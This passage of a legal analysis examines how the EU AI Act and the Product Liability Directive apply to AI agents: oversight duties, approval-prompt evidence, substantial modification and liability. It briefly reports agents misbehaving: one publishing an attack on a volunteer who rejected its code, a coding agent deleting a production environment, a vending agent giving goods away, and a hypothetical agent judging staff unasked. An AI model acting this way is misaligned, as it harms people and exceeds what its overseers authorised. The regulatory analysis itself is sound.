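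The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, until their design changes significantly. The exemption may not help providers of agents for long, because they often replace the underlying model.

### What the provider and the deployer owe

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 changes left the definitions of the two main roles, provider and deployer, intact. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A bank that builds an agent for its own loan officers is both a provider and a deployer.

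For a high-risk system, Articles 8 to 17 contain the provider's main duties, and Article 26 contains the deployer's.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Manages risks throughout the system's life | Suspends use and alerts the provider or distributor and the authority if following the instructions may create a risk |
| Data | Checks the quality of training, validation and testing data | Ensures that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
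| Records | Writes technical documentation and builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Instructions | Explains the system's purpose, capabilities and limits | Uses the system as the instructions require |
| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent people to oversee it |
| Performance | Achieves appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Monitors the system and reports serious incidents |
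| Organisation | Runs a quality management system | Informs affected workers, and people about whom an Annex III system helps to make decisions |

Most of the provider's work comes before the sale and most of the deployer's comes after it. The deployer's duties depend heavily on the provider's instructions. The deployer must follow them, base its monitoring on them, and carry out the oversight measures that the provider specified. If the instructions for a hiring agent require a recruiter to review every rejection, an employer that turns the reviews off has breached Article 26. If the instructions only recommend "appropriate human supervision", the employer has more freedom, and an authority would have better reason to ask whether the provider met its duty to explain the system.

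This gives providers a reason to write demanding instructions. A provider could require constant, expert attention that few customers will pay for, then cite the instructions when something goes wrong. The Act offers some protection against this because it also requires providers to manage the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that customers will ignore an impractical instruction.

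National authorities can fine either party up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies. An injured person can complain to an authority but cannot claim damages under the Act. A breach of the Act may still help them prove negligence.

### The overseer is an employee with a task

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to match the system's risks, its context and its level of autonomy, so a more autonomous system does bring a heavier duty here. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to:

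- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A junior clerk who understands the system but isn't allowed to overrule it would not meet this standard, nor would a senior manager who may overrule it but has never learned how it works. A trained senior person who has to check four hundred cases in a morning would lack the necessary support.

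The Act imposes no duty on the overseer personally. Its general term for the parties with duties is "operator", which covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, but not overseers. If a recruiter approves a discriminatory ranking without reading it, the authority has no basis in these rules for fining the recruiter. It can ask the employer whether the recruiter had the time and training to review it, and ask the provider whether the screen showed what the recruiter needed to see.

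The overseer can still be held responsible under other laws. An employer may discipline a careless employee, a patient may sue a doctor, and a prosecutor may bring charges if someone dies. The Act does not add to these risks. In a one-person business, the deployer and the overseer are the same person. A self-employed recruiter who uses a ranking program in their work, for example, has all the duties in the right-hand column.

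A person who uses an AI system for a "personal non-professional activity" is not a deployer, and the Act's provisions on scope also exempt such users from deployers' obligations. The exemption depends on the activity, so a café owner is not a deployer when an agent books their family holiday but becomes one when the same agent answers the café's customers. If people use an agent only for personal activities, the provider is usually the only party close to the user with any duties under the Act, and no one has to assign a human overseer.

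Sometimes the Act places little responsibility even on the provider. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program, that tried to contribute code to a software project in February 2026. After a volunteer rejected the contribution, the agent wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer. If the agent's owner ran it as a hobby, they were not a deployer. The Act does not apply to free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or come under the transparency rules, so the people who wrote the program would have few or no duties. The company that trained the underlying model may have duties, but these concern the model's general risks rather than a single insulting article. The volunteer would have to rely on defamation law and find out who the owner was.

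### Whether a person can supervise an agent

Article 14 rests on the assumption that a suitable person with suitable tools can keep an AI system under control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some evidence on how people supervise agents. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code users had to approve each action by default, but they could choose to have all actions approved automatically.

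Anthropic looked at interactive sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

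Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they now watch its work and step in when it goes wrong instead of checking each step. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and some of the early caution reflects the default setting. An interruption shows only that someone was watching at that moment. In a session with automatic approval and no interruptions, the user may have been following closely or may have been away.

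The study also covered 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of actions overall, with 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. The lower rate on complex tasks is a difficulty for the Act because human oversight would presumably be most useful there. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

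Nearly half of those actions were software engineering, which is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. In the areas listed in Annex III, errors are often invisible to the person watching. For example, an employer who rejects an applicant cannot find out whether that person would have been good at the job. Stepping in only when something looks wrong may therefore work less well in these areas.

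Anthropic advises legislators not to require human approval of every action an AI agent takes, since this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but the evidence it has published on approval prompts supports its advice. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and that 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

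Article 14 requires that the overseer can understand, override and stop the system. It does not require approval prompts, and a provider could comply through good monitoring and a reliable way to intervene. A provider whose high-risk agent relied on an approval button alone would be in a weak position, because the provider has to account for automation bias and published evidence now shows how strong that bias can be. A deployer that assigned someone to click "approve" hundreds of times a day would also have trouble, because it would need to explain what support that person received.

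### Whether the Act is ready for agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly because its drafters assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly between a few human parties. Each assumption is less reliable for agents. The paper opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better there, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation. An assessment before sale could easily have missed these failures, because the agent's performance depended on who was talking to it.

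The accuracy requirement has a related problem because it assumes that an output is right or wrong, as when a program identifies an object in a photograph. Gardhouse and Oueslati give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. No single allocation is correct, so it is unclear what level of accuracy the provider should declare in the instructions.

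Gardhouse and Oueslati's objection to the stop button is probably the most serious for the overseer. Agents act faster than a person can follow, and some of their actions cannot be undone. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the broker's agent has cancelled a customer's old policy but not yet bought the new one, halting it leaves the customer uninsured, which is not a "safe state". Gardhouse and Oueslati think Article 14 relies too much on human attention and that real control needs technical infrastructure, such as software that detects anomalies. The text allows such tools, since the provider must build in whatever measures effective oversight requires, but it does not specify them.

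Nannini and colleagues offer the main reply, which is that the legislature defined AI systems by what they do so that it would not have to amend the law for each new design. An agent meets every element of Article 3(1), and the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks for approval before each step and one that never does. On this view, the law deliberately leaves "agent" undefined. Under a statute on agents, a company could try to avoid its duties by arguing that its product is not quite an agent, and the omission prevents this too.

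The reply shows that the Act covers agents, which the critics mostly accept. They dispute whether anyone can carry out the Act's duties, and here Nannini and colleagues concede a good deal, concluding that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Once the rules apply, a provider may not sell a high-risk agent if it cannot make oversight possible, and it is responsible if it sells the agent anyway. If the technical standards can be met with a token stop button, providers will be able to sell agents that nobody can really control.

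The Act's human oversight requirements do not cover agents outside the high-risk category, including some that have already caused serious damage. Gardhouse and Oueslati recount that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Annex III does not list writing and deploying software as a high-risk use. Unless a coding agent's intended purpose brings it within the list in another way, for example as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, Article 14 does not require its provider to build in a stop button, and Article 26 does not require its deployer to assign anyone to oversee it.

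## The EU AI Act: when a deployer becomes the provider

A company that buys a high-risk AI system normally has a deployer's duties, which are lighter than a provider's. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, it takes over the provider's role if it changes the system in certain ways, some of which require no coding. This will probably happen more often with agents than with software that does one fixed job, because customers keep connecting agents to new tools and giving them new work. An agent can also take on work that nobody gave it, and Article 25 does not clearly cover that case.

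### Three ways to become the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text with the July 2026 amendments, covers distributors, importers, deployers and any other third party. They become the provider of a high-risk system if they:

- put their name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- make a substantial modification to such a system, and it remains high-risk;
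- change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that sells a vendor's ranking tool under its own brand becomes the provider, even though the tool works exactly as before. The agency and the vendor may allocate the provider's obligations differently by contract. Article 25 mentions such agreements only for rebranding, presumably because the vendor still understands the system and can keep meeting those obligations.

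Article 25(3) has a separate rule for makers of certain regulated products, such as toys and medical devices. A manufacturer that sells a high-risk AI safety component with its product, under its own name, is the component's provider even if another company built it. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Digital Omnibus moved machinery from this group to one whose AI requirements come from sector rules, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the requirements to those rules. When a company puts another firm's AI safety component in a factory robot, its duties will therefore depend mainly on the machinery rules.

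### The first assessment is the baseline

Most changes to an AI system do not affect anyone's role. The European Commission tells companies that, in principle, "the evolution of an AI system does not have legal implications". The exception is a substantial modification, which the Act defines by comparison with the initial conformity assessment. In that assessment, the provider shows, before selling a high-risk system, that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

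Article 3(23), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The same change can therefore be routine for one system and substantial for another. Suppose two employers each retrain a hiring tool on their own recent applications, and both tools become less accurate for older applicants. The first employer's vendor planned for retraining, tested its effects and set limits. The change stays within those limits, so the first employer remains a deployer. The second employer's vendor never considered retraining, so the second employer may have become a provider. Likewise,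 if a system keeps learning in use, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications under the Act.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that vendors can therefore choose how broad an assessment to make. A broad assessment costs more but lets customers adapt the system freely, while a narrow one is cheaper but leaves customers to reassess the system when they change it.

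Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department starts using the tool to decide on internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor foresaw none of this, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. Schnurr also describes smaller changes and leaves them open:

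- The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises. This is still recruitment, so the purpose may not have changed, but the tool would now judge accountants against a profile that the vendor tested on shop assistants. The loss of accuracy could be enough.
- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings screen. No code changes, but the risks might. The retailer's best argument is that a vendor who supplies a setting has foreseen its use.
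- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. The vendor remains the provider, though it may need a new assessment.

Schnurr lists changes to human oversight among the changes that can affect compliance. An employer that turns off human reviews may therefore become the provider if the vendor's assessment relied on those reviews.

A provider must reassess a substantially modified system. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. This helps a new provider only if it can get the original test results.

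### What the original provider still owes

Once someone else becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system", though it remains the provider of every unmodified copy it has sold. It must cooperate closely with the new provider. Schnurr complained in June 2026 that the extent of this duty was undetermined, and the Digital Omnibus has since made it more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, for example for testing. Article 25 also protects trade secrets, and the two providers will probably disagree about how much the original one may withhold.

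The original provider has no duty to cooperate if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. It may still owe some help under the rule on written agreements with suppliers, which has no such exception. A customer that ignores the restriction has to prove the accuracy of a model it cannot inspect, and may be unable to use the system lawfully.

A vendor's marketing can also determine whether its customer becomes a provider. DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines as in effect presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk unless the vendor excludes high-risk uses. Hogan Lovells considers this a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules, but it can benefit customers. If an assistant is already high-risk because its advertisements show it sorting job applications, an employer that uses it for hiring has not changed its purpose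 and remains a deployer. If the vendor excluded hiring everywhere, the same employer becomes the provider and gets no help from the vendor.

The customer and the vendor may both miss the change. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the vendor about a modification, and a vendor that sells online access to thousands of companies can rarely see what they do with the system.

### A general assistant in the HR department

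Three of Schnurr's examples begin with a general chat assistant that its vendor has not sold as a high-risk system.

In the simplest case, a company builds a recruiting tool on the assistant. The tool sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. This changes the assistant's intended purpose and makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it trained no model. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated job matching and ranking among the high-risk uses.

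In another example, a company gives the assistant to all its employees. HR staff still rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this use is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider. The Commission's draft guidelines help a little. As Mayer Brown summarises them, directing a person to relevant data can be preparatory work, which may be exempt, while a specific recommendation or evaluation is "decisive". A plain summary is closer to preparatory work, while a table that marks one candidate as stronger is decisive. The comparison may also count as profiling, which rules out the exemption.

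The company may not have changed the intended purpose, however. The provider specifies that purpose, and a recruiter who types a question into a chat window has specified nothing. If the head of HR distributes a template for comparing candidates and tells everyone to use it, the company has done almost the same thing as the company that built the tool. If a single recruiter makes comparisons against company policy, it is hard to say that the company changed the purpose. Most real cases will fall between these two, where managers know about the practice but have never discussed it. A sensible authority would ask what the managers knew and whether they relied on the results.

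### When nobody assigned the work

In the third example, the vendor gives the assistant the ability to plan and use other software, and the customer connects it to internal systems. Schnurr warns that such an agent may contribute to high-risk purposes "even where no operator has explicitly deployed it" for them.

Suppose a manager asks the agent to keep a team's projects on schedule. The agent reads the project records, finds that two employees often finish late, and starts giving important tasks to their colleagues. The two employees lose opportunities because of a judgement that no human made or requested. Managing workers is one of the Act's high-risk areas, and under the Commission's draft, that area is broad enough to include allocating work and evaluating staff.

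Article 25 fits this case badly because someone has to "modify the intended purpose" to become the provider. The manager only asked for a schedule. The vendor sold a general assistant and may have excluded personnel decisions in all its documents. The agent cannot be the provider because it is neither a person nor an organisation. Read literally, the Act still treats the assistant as an ordinary system, and nobody owes the two employees any of the high-risk duties.

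Interpretation can close this gap in two ways. The first is to hold the vendor responsible. Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would be particularly ready to treat a high-risk use as intended if the system's capabilities make that use feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A vendor that gives an agent access to personnel records can foresee that the agent will evaluate personnel. But this works only against vendors whose documents are careless, because consistently excluding high-risk uses keeps the product out of the high-risk class however the agent behaves.

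The other reading is that the customer's failure to stop the agent counts as a decision. If managers learn that the agent is judging their staff and leave it running, they have arguably adopted the new purpose. This is the better reading because it gives the provider's duties to someone who can stop the harm. However, it favours companies that avoid finding out what their agents do, and the Act requires deployers to monitor a system only if it is already high-risk.

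The gap is smaller for an agent that is high-risk from the start. When such an agent drifts, Nannini and colleagues ask where anticipated adaptation ends and substantial modification begins. A hiring agent might remember which candidates recruiters liked and gradually favour similar people. Even if this takes the agent beyond the limits in its assessment, no third party has modified it, so the original provider keeps that role and its duties.

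### Agents that create other agents

Some agents create other agents while they run, writing instructions for each one and giving it tools. Suppose a company asks a general agent to fill a vacancy. The agent creates one sub-agent to advertise the job, another to score the applications and a third to arrange interviews. The scoring sub-agent does high-risk work, though no human designed it and it may exist for only ten minutes.

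It makes more sense to treat the sub-agent as part of the agent that created it than as a separate AI system, which would need a conformity assessment before its first use and have no obvious provider to carry one out. The Commission's draft approach of assessing linked agents as one system supports this. Who counts as the provider then depends on who gave the combined system the purpose of recruitment. A company that asks an agent to fill a vacancy has come close to deciding to use AI for recruitment, so it is probably the provider. If the company only asked the agent to reduce its managers' workload, and the agent began recruiting without being asked, the case is the same as that of the agent that judged employees.

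A provider of a high-risk agent can plan for this by stating in its assessment which kinds of sub-agent the system may create, which tools they may have and what they must record. A sub-agent within those limits is a planned change. If the assessment doesn't provide for a sub-agent that searches applicants' social media, creating one is an unplanned change, and the original provider would be responsible for it because nobody else made the change. A provider that cannot set such limits would struggle to pass the first assessment.

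### Four linked systems in a hospital

Risk can also change without a substantial modification to any single system. Schnurr imagines a hospital that buys four AI systems from four vendors and connects them. Before surgery, System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications. System B suggests anaesthetic doses, which are more cautious for patients whom A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward for deterioration, with tighter alarm thresholds for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest to avoid constant false alarms. System D uses C's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

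The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on newer data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But A's scores now mean something slightly different, and B and C may be receiving inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them. If the new version moves an elderly patient from high risk to low, System C loosens its alarm thresholds, and the nurses find out later than they would have with the old version that the patient is getting worse. Nobody has assessed how the three systems work together, although each vendor can produce a valid assessment of its own.

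The hospital is the only party that chose to connect the four systems, so one could argue that it developed a new system and is its provider. The Commission's single-system approach gives this argument limited support. That approach appears in the guidance on the uses listed in Annex III, while medical devices are usually high-risk under the separate rule for regulated products. As provider, the hospital would also have to assess four products whose inner workings belong to other companies. The argument is stronger against the insurance broker in the last section, who combined three agents from different companies to price health insurance. Annex III lists that purpose, so the broker is probably the provider of the combined system.

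The hospital may be responsible even as a deployer, because its duty to check the input data it controls arguably covers the scores that pass from A to C. On that view, it should test the connected systems whenever one of them changes. This would work only if System A's vendor announced its updates, and Schnurr finds little in the Act on how companies should notify each other.

### The one-third rule for models

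The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the duties of model providers set a separate test for general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' summary of the guidelines, the Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

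Developers measure training computation in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. If the original model took 3×10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model on its own documents with 10^21 operations uses one ten-thousandth of the threshold amount. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold.

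Many developers do not publish their training computation. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure, it must use a threshold of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other models. Oddly, a company that uses 5×10^24 operations to modify the model above is well below the threshold if it knows the original figure, but above it if it does not.

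Computation is a rough measure of a modification's effect. Further training that uses a tiny fraction of the threshold amount can remove a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, which may change its systemic risk. The Commission says it will judge significance case by case, so staying below the one-third threshold is not a complete defence.

No guidance from July 2026 appears to have changed the rule. Mayer Brown gives two dates for the guidelines on models, 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026, but the European Commission's overview of the Act dates them to July 2025. The guidelines the Commission adopted in July 2026 concern transparency.

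The rule for models is separate from Article 25. The company that built a recruiting tool on a general assistant is the provider of a high-risk system even though it used no computation for training. A company that heavily retrains a model to write advertisements may be the provider of a model without having a high-risk system. Schnurr adds that a recital to the Act generally exempts companies that use their own model purely internally, unless the model has systemic risk, affects people's rights or is essential to a service for others.

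### Too many providers or none

Schnurr worries most that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Maintaining software normally involves frequent updates, and a company that fears a new conformity assessment may leave a flawed system unfixed. A company that becomes a provider by accident is also in breach from the first day, because it should have completed the assessment beforehand. Schnurr would exempt routine changes and suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. The paper appeared in a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Companies like these would benefit from a high threshold, but the argument about updates is still sound.

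An earlier paper, CERRE (2025), goes further, arguing that fixed roles become counterproductive once a system is on the market, when harms are harder to foresee and several companies influence them. It proposes holding every company in the chain accountable. This suits the hospital, where each vendor holds part of the necessary information, but would be less helpful to a rejected job applicant, who could face several companies blaming one another.

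Setting the threshold too high has different consequences under different parts of Article 25. If an authority decides that a change to a high-risk system was not substantial, the system still has its original provider, and the customer still has a deployer's duties. If it decides that a company did not change a general assistant's purpose, the assistant is not high-risk, and neither the vendor nor the company has any high-risk duties. Authorities therefore have reason to be lenient about updates and stricter about changes of purpose, especially when a company knows what its agent is doing and benefits from it.

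The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification and the value chain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* shows that the amended Act requires them but sets no deadline, and MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported that the Commission planned several sets of AI Act guidelines for 2026. In its May draft on high-risk classification, the Commission said it was still preparing the Article 25 guidelines. Its overview of the Act, as it stood in September 2026, describes published guidelines on the definition of an AI system, prohibited practices, general-purpose models and transparency, but none on substantial modification or the value chain. Companies are already choosing and adapting the systems they will use when the high-risk rules take effect.

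## The EU Product Liability Directive: software as a product under its maker's control

Injured people cannot claim damages under the AI Act. Their main EU claim against the company that built a system comes from the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which each member state must write into national law. Victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the published text said 9 December until it was corrected in May 2026). Whether a system counts as autonomous makes no difference, but the manufacturer's control over the product after the sale matters a lot, and most developers of AI agents keep much of that control.

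### Software and its manufacturers

The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive, which replaces it, expressly includes software, however it is supplied. An agent that runs in the cloud for a monthly fee is therefore a product, just like the program inside a robot.

Information is not a product under the Directive, so nobody is liable under it for the contents of an e-book. A chatbot's advice is a more difficult case. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, its developer could argue that information caused the harm. The patient could reply that software producing such information is unsafe. The patient's argument seems better, because the Directive excludes the content of files but not what a program does when it runs. The developer could hardly make the same argument about an agent that sets the dose on a pump itself.

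A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one designed or made, or sells one under their own name or trademark. The definition also covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a hospital that builds a triage system and uses it on patients is a manufacturer. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles), courts should also treat a provider under the AI Act as a manufacturer.

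The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. If the model inside a robot is defective, the company that trained it is probably liable too, unless it can prove that the defect came from the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions.

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the goods is liable. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. These rules suit physical goods better than software, because a foreign developer can sell an agent directly over the internet. If that developer has no representative in the EU, the victim may have nobody there to sue.

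### Control after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect is due to software, a connected service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided the cause was within the "manufacturer's control".

A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through another company. It also has control over components and modifications that it supplies, makes or consents to. Connected services count as components when the product could not perform one of its functions without them, as with live traffic data for a navigation system. Internet access does not count, though a product that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may be defective.

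The directive gives the example of a smart television that its maker advertises as including a video app, which the buyer has to download from another company. The makers of the television and the app are both liable for defects in the app. But a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. A developer that presents another firm's email connector as part of its agent would therefore be liable for defects in the connector, while one that publishes an open interface and lets customers find their own connectors probably would not. A drawback is that this gives developers some reason not to vet the tools their agents use.

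Developers can update nearly all commercial agents remotely, so most agents stay under their maker's control for years. The Directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer is liable if the lack of an update makes its product unsafe, unless it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. The Directive gives no date on which control ends. A developer that announces the end of support but could still send an update arguably remains in control until the victim's right to compensation expires. That right usually expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

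### Learning and the test of defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration. Warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe. A developer whose agent is safe only if someone carefully checks hundreds of actions a day would therefore struggle to blame the person who stopped checking.

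Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Unlike in negligence, the manufacturer is not excused merely because the behaviour was unpredictable.

Read broadly, the recital would make all unexpected harmful behaviour a defect. On a narrower reading, the claimant must still show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but the manufacturer cannot use the product's learning as a defence. The narrower reading fits the directive better because the articles require proof of a defect and a recital cannot override them. The choice of reading matters little for a cleaning robot that learns to push babies aside, but it matters more for a diagnostic tool that misses one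 tumour in a thousand, since the public may not be entitled to expect perfection.

The manufacturer also has a "development risk" defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. Developers of neural networks often cannot explain why a system did something, but that alone does not establish the defence, which depends on whether the defect was discoverable. If a test would have revealed the dangerous behaviour, the defence fails.

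### When a modifier takes the manufacturer's place

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, is treated as its manufacturer. Where product safety law has its own test of substantial modification, as the AI Act does, that test applies. Otherwise, a substantial modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard or increase the risk. The company is not liable if it proves that the harm came from a part that its modification did not affect.

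If the vendor authorised the modification, it happened within the vendor's control, and the vendor remains the manufacturer. A vendor that approves a customer's plan to retrain its agent will therefore find it hard to deny responsibility for the result.

An agent can also change substantially through its own learning. The original manufacturer is normally responsible for such a change because it still controls the software. Under the recitals, the changed system counts as newly placed on the market, which restarts the ten-year period.

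### What the claimant has to prove

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents and present them in a form that is easy to understand. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. In five situations, the court presumes part of the case:

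| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
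| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The second will help more victims of AI systems once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply because, under the recitals, a missing logging function is a breach if the law requires one. The last presumption was written with technology like AI in mind. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make the case hard to prove. The claimant still needs some evidence that a defect is likely, so an unexplained accident may not be enough.

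### One claim from injury to judgment

English negligence law might not compensate the infant injured by a household robot for reasons nobody could discover. Suppose the same accident happens in Lithuania, with a robot the family bought from a shop in 2027. A company outside the EU made the robot, and a Polish company imported it. The manufacturer sends an update that makes the robot clean faster, and a week later the robot hits the infant.

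The parents sue the manufacturer and the importer on the child's behalf. They have three years to do so from when they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who may be liable. They present the hospital's report and the date of the update, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the robot's log and its tests of the new software. The log shows that the robot drove at the child without slowing down, but not why. In the tests, the new version failed to recognise crawling children more often than the old one.

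The parents first argue that hitting a child is an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer replies that a rare recognition error is nothing like the recitals' example of a bottle that explodes in someone's hand. If the court agrees with the manufacturer, the parents can argue that nobody can reconstruct what the neural network did and that the test results make a defect likely. The court then presumes a defect. It also presumes the causal link, because collisions are typical of a robot that fails to recognise people.

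The manufacturer's three remaining defences all fail. It cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale, because its own update caused it, or that the defect was undiscoverable, because its own tests had shown the problem. Its third defence is that the parents were careless to leave the child on the floor with the robot running. Under the Directive, a court may reduce compensation for the fault of the injured person or of anyone for whom that person is responsible. An infant is not responsible for its parents, so on the Directive's wording their carelessness counts as a third party's and does not reduce the award. National law may still let the manufacturer recover part of the compensation from the parents.

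The court holds the manufacturer and the importer jointly liable, so the family can collect the full amount from either. The award covers medical costs and lost future earnings, plus pain and suffering as far as Lithuanian law allows. A clause in the terms of sale that caps the manufacturer's liability has no effect on the child's claim. If the tests had shown no problem, the family would have had to rely on the argument about obvious malfunction and could have lost.

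### Which member states are ready

The family chose its country well. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the Directive. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. The other 24 were at three stages:

- **Draft legislation:** Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. The German, Dutch and Slovak bills were the furthest along.
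- **First steps, but no published draft:** Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania.
- **No known public progress:** Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain.

A victim generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company before the state has written it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, courts would have to apply the old national rules, reading them in line with the new Directive as far as possible.

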